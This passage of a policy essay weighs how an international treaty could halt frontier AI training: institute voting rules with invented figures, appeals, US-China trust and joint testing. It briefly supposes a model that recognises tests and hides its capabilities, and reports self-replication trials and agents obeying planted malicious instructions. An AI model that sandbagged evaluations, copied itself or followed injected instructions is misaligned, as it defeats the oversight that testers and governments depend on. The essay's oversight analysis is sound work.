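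France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. During the 30 days that followed, Britain offered Iran an extension if it cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious talks. On 19 September, the resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, so it failed without a veto, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned that weekend.

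The dispute about whether they really returned has exposed several weaknesses that a halt treaty could avoid:

- The resolution did not settle whether a country that had left the deal kept its right to complain. The United States left in 2018 and tried to restore the sanctions in 2020. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) defended the attempt on the ground that the resolution listed the United States by name. Almost every other member of the Council rejected the claim.
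- Opponents could say that the Europeans had skipped a step. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argues that they first had to exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure.
- The power had an expiry date. The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, about seven weeks after the notice, so the Europeans had to use it or lose it.
- The sanctions came back without the people who monitor them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work, and that Russia and China rejected all eight experts proposed for its panel.

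Under a reversed veto in an AI treaty, the testers' finding would start the halt, and governments would vote on whether to let training resume. A veto would then prolong a halt instead of preventing one. But China could use it to keep an American model stopped indefinitely, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. The power would be tolerable only if it expired within weeks.

### Five institutes voting

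Suppose that five institutes test every model. Each catches 70% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, so one institute's mistake tells you nothing about whether another will make the same one. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance that all five miss a dangerous model is 0.3 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.2%. If any one institute can start a halt, the group therefore catches 99.8% of dangerous models. The other rules work out as follows:

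| Votes needed to start a halt | Dangerous models caught | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any two | 97% | 8% |
| Any three | 84% | 0.9% |
| Three, including one veto-holder | 64% | 0.5% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

Five institutes that decide by a three-vote majority are better than a single institute at both catching danger and avoiding false alarms. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a general version of this in 1785, for juries whose members are each more likely to be right than wrong. Requiring unanimity loses the advantage in catching danger, because one institute that misses the danger can block a halt.

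The veto does more harm than good even when the veto-holder is honest. It lowers the share of dangerous models caught by 20 percentage points, but lowers the share of safe models halted by less than half a point. If the veto-holder suppressed half of its alarms for political reasons, the group would catch only 32% of dangerous models. With two honest veto-holders, presumably the United States and China, it would catch 48%.

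The best voting rule depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with halting a safe one. In the earlier invented case, 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and missing one is 99 times as bad as halting a safe model. Any-two voting would stop about 48 dangerous models and 77 safe ones. Any-three voting would stop about 42 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. It would be worse overall than any-two voting because the six or seven extra misses outweigh the 69 needless halts it avoids. Any-one voting would stop nearly all 50 dangerous models but also about 390 safe ones.

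Assuming that every institute will vote honestly is optimistic. If any two votes could trigger a halt, two institutes acting for a rival could stop every model they disliked. If three votes were needed, those two could not force a halt alone, but by always voting yes they would raise the share of safe models halted from 0.9% to 27%. If two institutes always voted no, the group would catch only 34% of dangerous models. A low threshold is therefore safe only if halts are short enough that some abuse is tolerable.

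### When institutes make the same mistakes

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the institutes make errors independently. Institutes that use the same test on the same version of a model will usually get the same answer, right or wrong. If the five institutes share one test for half of all models and work independently on the rest, any-three voting catches 77% of dangerous models and halts 5.4% of safe ones. If they share the test for every model, every voting rule catches 70% of dangerous models and halts 10% of safe ones, the same as a single institute, and using 20 institutes instead of five would not change this.

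A clean result is less reliable when institutes share tests. If the institutes were fully independent, a model cleared under any-three voting would have about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, just below the hypothetical 1% threshold for a halt. If they used a shared test half of the time, the chance would be about 1.3%, which is too high to let training continue.

Real institutes share a lot, as the network's joint exercises showed, and developers would probably offer every institute the same access to the same checkpoint. Each step towards harmonised tests would make the institutes' votes less independent. The worst case is a model that recognises tests and hides its capabilities, because it could fool all five institutes in the same way. Their errors would then be most correlated on the models that are most important to catch.

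A treaty could require the institutes to use different methods. One could study the model's weights, another the records of internal use, and a third could interview staff, with each writing tests that the others never see. Trials with planted faults would show how often the institutes miss the same ones. If two institutes each miss 30% of faults independently, both will miss the same 9%. If the share that both miss is closer to 30%, the treaty should count them as one vote.

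### Whether the developer's country votes

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties let the accused country speak but not vote, whereas Iraq voted on its own case at the IAEA. A halt treaty should exclude the home institute from the vote, but it would also have to lower the number of votes required. If it still required three, the missing vote would have the same effect as a vote against, and the four remaining institutes would catch 65% of dangerous models, almost exactly the share they would catch if the home institute had a veto. Requiring two votes out of four would catch 92% and halt about 5% of safe models.

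The home institute should still run tests and explain its results, since it will often have the best access. It should also be able to start a halt alone, since few would suspect it of bias against its own side. The other members would then have to pause similar runs.

### Who sits on the council

Any decision that is more than technical would need a council of governments. The IAEA's outgoing Board currently fills 13 seats with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. An AI council chosen the same way would always include the United States and China, and elected members could speak for countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from a loss of control over AI.

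The seats the founders choose may last for decades. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) calls one part of its history of the disputes over the IAEA Board "Consultations Without End". IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the change has not taken effect because two-thirds of all members must accept it. According to the IAEA, the number of acceptances required continues to grow. A halt treaty should set a date for the seats to change automatically, by a formula that members agree at the start.

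### A short automatic halt, then a vote

The most promising design lets the institutes impose a short halt immediately and leaves the slower decision on a longer halt to governments. If two institutes reported danger, training would stop at a stated hour for 30 days without a government vote. During those 30 days, the institutes would run deeper tests and the council would vote on whether to extend the halt.

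One advantage of an automatic halt is speed. It could begin the same day, whereas the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* normally require 72 hours' notice even to call an unscheduled meeting. A false alarm would delay the developer by one month, so the low threshold of two votes would be acceptable. Ministers would also vote after seeing the second round of tests, when the evidence is better and the developer has had time to reply. Similarly, British ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but the regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days.

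The drafters would have to decide what happens if the council can't agree by day 30. If the halt lapsed, a government could free its company's model by stalling. If it continued indefinitely, few governments would sign. A reasonable compromise, modelled on the test-ban treaty, would continue the halt for a second month unless a majority of the whole council voted to end it. Any longer halt would need a majority in favour. No member should have a veto at either point, because one government could then block the decision, as happened in the Security Council's votes on Syria.

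Renewals can also become routine. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet every president since Carter has renewed the one he declared over Iran in November 1979. The council should therefore vote at each renewal on a new report from the testers, with the developer's reply attached.

The design has several risks:

- Two institutes could declare the same danger again whenever a halt ran out. The treaty should let them restart the clock only with new evidence, such as a test they had not run before.
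- An institute might time its alarm to damage a rival. The test-ban treaty can make a country that abuses the procedure pay the costs, or suspend its right to request inspections. For AI, a penalty would have to allow for honest error, since even an honest institute in the invented example raises a false alarm on one safe model in ten. The treaty could require a third vote from an institute only if its false alarms became much more frequent than its record in trials.
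- Testers may soften their reports because the reports have consequences, as ElBaradei did over Iran. A 30-day pause should tempt them less than an open-ended halt would.
- Thirty days is long enough for governments to lobby council members or threaten their trade. A secret ballot would help a little, but it would also hide how each government voted from its own people.
- The paused model would still exist. Unless the treaty also restricted its use inside the company, it could go on writing code for its successor while training stood still.

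### Appeals

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong needs a way to appeal it. Neither the outline by Scholefield and colleagues nor the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* mentions an appeal against an order to stop training, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves disputes to negotiation.

The halt should stay in force during the appeal. Under British workplace safety law, an appeal suspends an inspector's order to correct a breach, but an order shutting down an activity that could seriously injure someone stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. A model that might escape human control clearly belongs with the dangerous activities.

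Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have had to accept a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But an appeal suspends the ruling. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until too few were left to hear cases, so since December 2019 a losing country has been able to escape a ruling by appealing it. If an appeal suspended an AI halt, any government that could block the appointment of judges could keep every appealed halt suspended indefinitely. Judges in a halt treaty should stay in office until their successors arrive, whether or not an appeal suspends the halt.

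Treaty disputes traditionally go to the International Court of Justice. The IAEA's statute sends disagreements about its interpretation there unless the parties choose another method, while the test-ban treaty does so only if both sides consent. The court usually takes years over a full case, so it could settle what a halt treaty means but would be too slow to decide whether a particular training run may resume. A standing panel could decide that within two weeks. It might have three technical experts and two lawyers, none from the developer's country or from an institute that raised the alarm.

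The appeals panel should ask whether the institutes followed the agreed procedure and whether a reasonable tester could have relied on their evidence. If it judged the model's danger itself, it would need its own testers and months of work, and would become a second deciding body. But it should be able to order a repeat of any test that looks unreliable.

Appeals should be allowed against decisions to clear a model as well as decisions to halt one. A government or institute that thinks the group has wrongly cleared a model should be able to ask for a review, because a missed alarm is a worse mistake than a false one. Under the test-ban treaty, if the council rejects an inspection, "no further action on the request shall be taken". A halt treaty should at least let an institute ask again the next day if it has new evidence.

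### Who lifts the halt

Under the test-ban treaty, if the inspectors recommend ending an inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the council reject the recommendation within 72 hours. A halt could end in the same way once three institutes, including at least one that raised the alarm, reported that the danger had passed. The institutes that raised the alarm know best what worried them, but they may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so the agreement of one should be enough. If none of them agreed, the council could still lift the halt by a two-thirds vote, with the institutes' objections published.

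Correcting a model's behaviour usually takes more training, so a halt that forbade all training could leave the developer unable to fix the model and earn that report. The testers could license small corrective runs, with a fixed computing budget and a checkpoint before and after each one. Because the model might only have learned to hide the behaviour, they should repeat the original tests and also run new ones that the developer has not seen.

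Lifting a halt on the whole field would be harder, because there would be no single model to fix and retest. The testers could report whether monitoring and control methods had improved, but whether they had improved enough would depend on how much risk people will accept. The council should therefore vote on that question, and the treaty should require the date of the vote to be set when the halt begins.

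## Whether China and the United States would accept the finding

A council without vetoes could vote to halt an American or a Chinese model, but it could not make either country obey. Either could leave the treaty and veto any UN Security Council response. Most frontier training happens in these two countries, so if one of them rejected a finding and kept training, the other would probably soon resume. A halt therefore needs a finding that both governments believe, including the one that hoped for the opposite result, even though neither controls the other's testers.

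### Who would test models for China

China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA brings together several existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao leads. Most of its members appear in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey of Chinese bodies doing similar work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that, at the time of the launch, China was promoting AI as an engine of growth and also talking more concretely about catastrophic risks.

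CnAISDA has no testing staff like the British institute's. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests the Chinese government had not yet decided how to approach AI safety. Its early role was mainly diplomatic. The network of safety institutes left China out at its founding, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the new association as a bid for a seat. China still isn't a member, but Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reports that delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea attended a workshop on the role of such institutes alongside Shanghai's yearly AI conference.

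If China joined the network, the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious candidate to do its testing. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models that covered self-replication, deception and hacking, among other dangers, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". But the laboratory also builds its own large models, and Otto Barten chose the institutes mainly because they are independent of the developers. Chinese testers would also probably be unable to publish a finding that the country's leaders wanted to keep quiet. Washington would therefore have little reason to believe a clean result on a Chinese model.

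### What China has asked for

China's stated position is closer to a halt treaty than America's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern it. It also opposed "exclusive groups", which presumably included networks like the one Britain and the United States formed a year later. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

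None of these proposals would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. The World AI Cooperation Organization mostly focuses on sharing the technology with developing countries and aligning rules, so it resembles a development agency more than the IAEA. China also gives up little by calling for human control while American companies are ahead, since a halt would affect those companies first.

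Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in March 2024, Yao and other leading Chinese researchers joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a statement listing red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another was that no system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. A further statement, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that outsiders could verify and for a body to coordinate national AI safety authorities, which is close to what a deciding body would need.

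Chinese researchers have also published unwelcome results about Chinese models. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had crossed a red line by copying itself in nine of ten trials, while a model from the American company Meta had done so in five of ten. The test was easier than it sounds, because the models only had to start a second copy on computers that already held their weights. The academic paper had no consequences for Alibaba, so it doesn't show that anyone could have published the result if a halt had depended on it.

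### How China has voted on inspectors' findings

China's votes at the IAEA, the OPCW and the Security Council show how it treats conclusions that Western governments support.

| Proposal | China's vote |
|---|---|
| IAEA Board finds North Korea in non-compliance, 1993 | Against |
| IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance, 2005 | Abstained |
| IAEA Board reports Iran to the Security Council, 2006 | In favour |
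| IAEA Board finds Syria in non-compliance, 2011 | Against |
| Security Council sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks, February 2017 | Against (a veto) |
| Security Council drafts to renew the team identifying the attackers, late 2017 (all vetoed by Russia) | Abstained |
| OPCW members let the organisation identify attackers, 2018 | Against |
| OPCW members suspend Syria's right to vote, 2021 | Against |
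| IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance, 2025 | Against |

China supported one of these nine proposals. The table leaves out uncontested proposals, so it makes China's record look a little worse than it is. China also voted for Security Council sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and on North Korea after its nuclear tests. It seems to support action when the evidence is plain, as with a nuclear explosion, or when the major powers have already agreed on a policy. It seems to resist when the case rests on inference or when Washington is leading the campaign, and both would be true of a finding that people were close to losing control of a Chinese model.

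China has often objected to the consequences of a finding. In 1993 it wanted talks with North Korea and opposed sending the case to the Security Council. In 2025 it blamed the Iranian crisis largely on the United States, which had abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018. A treaty could therefore ask governments to accept the measurements separately from the response. An automatic halt would be faster but would make agreement on the facts harder for both powers, because a government that opposes the halt will dispute the finding.

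In all of these cases the accused was another country. American behaviour is no more reassuring, since the United States invaded Iraq after inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme there.

### When the American institute tested DeepSeek

The American institute has already judged a rival's product. In September 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged in ability, most clearly in hacking and software engineering. The institute also tested their security:

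- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their material.
- The same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

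The first two results matter for safety, and others can check them because DeepSeek publishes its weights. DeepSeek had acknowledged that open models like its own are easier to jailbreak, in safety tests it published in *Nature* that same month. A Chinese tester could still object to the comparison, because CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models without the filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, while GPT-5 customers get whatever protections OpenAI provides.

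The third result is legitimate to measure, but it is political, and including it made the whole evaluation look like part of a contest. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reinforced that impression by using the results to argue that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In February 2025, China's foreign ministry had already objected to other countries' bans on DeepSeek as the politicisation of technology, and Lutnick's comments made it easy to dismiss CAISI's report in the same way. For a halt treaty, the institutes should publish safety results separately, and no minister should announce them.

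Britain's institute has since worked with the American one on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. A second institute makes a technical mistake less likely, but it wouldn't reassure Beijing much, because Britain and the United States are allies that share intelligence.

Chinese institutes can't test American models as easily as American institutes can test Chinese ones. An American tester can download a leading Chinese model and do almost anything to it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights private and don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese tester can't lawfully buy even ordinary access from them. This asymmetry might disappear if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. Open weights also don't help either side judge a training run in progress, because companies release them only after training ends.

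### What Washington has refused

The United States has opposed even mild international oversight of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel cannot test a model or give anyone an order, and two of its 40 members are American.

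Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. His position isn't entirely consistent, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that both he and Xi Jinping wanted regulations.

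Foreign testing of American models is even less likely. If the White House could ask companies to hold models back from the British institute, it would surely refuse to let a Chinese one test them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, calls the American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "There's no turning back on this."

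Congress could change the American position. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a law imposing these measures would be domestic, and its supporters would still have to persuade a president to accept findings from abroad.

### Who gains from a halt

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. His suspicion is reasonable for one kind of treaty.

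If Chinese developers were eight months behind, a treaty that halted training of any model above a certain level of ability would stop the Americans first, and the Chinese could keep training until they reached that level. A six-month halt would cut the American lead from eight months to two. If the treaty instead stopped all frontier training at once, the lead would stay at eight months, and China would have agreed to remain behind. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it would not give up that chance for little in return.

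In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their largest warships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japan grew to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. A halt lasting months would be easier to accept than a permanent ratio, but China and the United States would still ask which of them each finding helped.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

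The two governments have discussed AI risks, with interruptions, since 2023. According to China Central Television, the talks began at the San Francisco summit that year and led to a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The discussions resumed under Trump. Officials discussed guardrails during his visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent linked China's interest in them to the American lead in AI, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Negotiators also held a session on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

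At the summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name for the technology, which is a poor sign for a treaty that would depend on the meaning of "loss of control".

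The incident channel matters to a halt treaty because the two need some of the same parts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Technical staff would run the channel, perhaps from the existing safety institutes. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such an alert would be a small trigger finding, because one government would be reporting that one of its own country's models had done something dangerous, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

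By mid-November, nobody had made these arrangements public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had spoken of exchanging "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would be a first step towards shared tests, but China's public summary of the agreement didn't mention testing.

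Trump and Xi discussed AI, among many other subjects, when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

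The military understanding is less useful for a halt treaty than it sounds, because a country can promise to keep a person in charge of missile launches without running any tests, stopping any training or giving up any of its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That seems right for the next year or two. But Chan also argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more room to allow these talks. Quiet technical work could go on within them.

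### Measuring together

American and Soviet scientists once had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 their governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. They had estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula suited to the rock in Nevada. The rock at the main Soviet test site carries those waves better, so the formula made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

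In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, each government brought instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, so that both could compare their methods on the same event. They then agreed on how to check the treaty's limit on the size of tests, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

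AI institutes could start the same way, with models that both sides can download, so no company would have to give anyone access. The Chinese and American institutes would pick one open model from each country and each write half of the tests. Both would run all of the tests on both models, and each would submit a digital fingerprint of its results before seeing the other's. The institutes would learn whether any disagreements came from the models, the computing budgets or the scoring.

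Each side would have to reveal some details of its tests, which would matter most for tests of hacking and weapons abilities. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown or hides an ability would be less sensitive and more relevant to loss of control. The main limitation is that open models are already trained and usually behind the frontier. The exercise would show whether the testers could agree, but it couldn't produce a halt-triggering finding about a model still in training.

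### Paired verdicts

For a closed model, the home institute could run the tests and the rival's institute could judge the records. Each institute would then sign its own verdict. The home country would have to show its rival detailed evidence about its best model, and the rival would have to accept evidence it hadn't gathered.

The invented institutes from the voting example each catch 70% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to judge a model dangerous would halt 49% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, while requiring only one would halt 91% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones. But the institutes may not be honest. If each always cleared its own country's models and condemned the rival's, requiring both verdicts would never halt a model, and requiring only one would halt every model.

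An institute would have less reason to raise an alarm about a foreign model in bad faith if the alarm also paused similar training in its own country. This works best when the two countries are about equally advanced in AI. A country that is well behind has no similar run to pause, so it could stop the leader while losing almost nothing. The treaty could require that country to pause its own largest run instead, whatever the run's size.

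Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazil's. The two governments had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, so the inspections confirmed an agreement that both wanted. China and the United States have made no similar decision about AI.

### A third country as host

A neutral country could own the computers where both sides run their tests. Testers from each country would work in the same building, the host would keep the logs, and neither side would need access to the other's territory. Singapore is probably the best candidate. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, has run joint tests for it, and has brought Chinese and American researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Britain offers itself as an honest broker, but Beijing is unlikely to see it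 as neutral because the British institute has worked jointly with the American one.

The developers would have to either send their weights to the host, which risks theft, or let the host connect to models on their own computers, which their governments could prevent. The host would also have to resist pressure from both powers, which would be hard for a small country that trades heavily with each.

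Several hosts might cope better with that pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to share testing facilities and make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements. Threatening to close a large market would give a host bargaining power. But the threat would matter most to companies that want to sell there, and a government that mainly wanted a military advantage could keep its model off the market and continue training.

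### A seat in the network, or the UN

Admitting China to the institutes' network is the least demanding option. China would have to name a real testing body, and the other members would have to share methods with it. The usual worry is that tests of hacking ability would help the Chinese military. The network could at first limit China to loss-of-control work and keep hacking tests among the other members. The American institute is the most likely to oppose China's admission, because its duties include tracking competition with China and resisting foreign regulation.

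Membership alone wouldn't make the United States trust a Chinese institute's finding. Testing institutes on models with planted faults could help, and both countries already accept similar grading of their chemical laboratories by the OPCW. These trials would show that an institute was competent, but not that it was honest about its own country's models.

A finding by the UN's scientific panel would suit China best, since Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has two experts on the panel. The United States would have to accept a body whose members it voted against. The panel also has no testers, and a yearly summary is far too slow for a training run. It could instead approve the test methods and publish them before any model is in dispute, leaving the institutes to apply them. I expect China would accept this and the United States would refuse during Trump's term, which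 ends in January 2029.

### What would settle the question

Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written definition of an incident, named technical staff on both sides and a joint test of two open models would be better signs that the two countries would accept a finding than another statement about human control. Their institutes could finish the test in a few months if the governments allowed it. If the governments can't agree on open models, where no company's secrets are at stake, they won't agree on a closed model in training.

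The first real alert through the incident channel would also be better evidence of a halt treaty's chances than any promise made beforehand, because a government would have to admit something embarrassing. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the episode would show whether Washington would report it promptly and whether Beijing would accept that it was an accident.

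The hardest evidence to get is for each institute to publish a finding against its own country's leading developer before the other country has found the same fault. One such finding could be a fluke. If both institutes did this several times, and the other country's testers reproduced the results, each government would have a reason to believe the other's institute when it reported that a model was safe.
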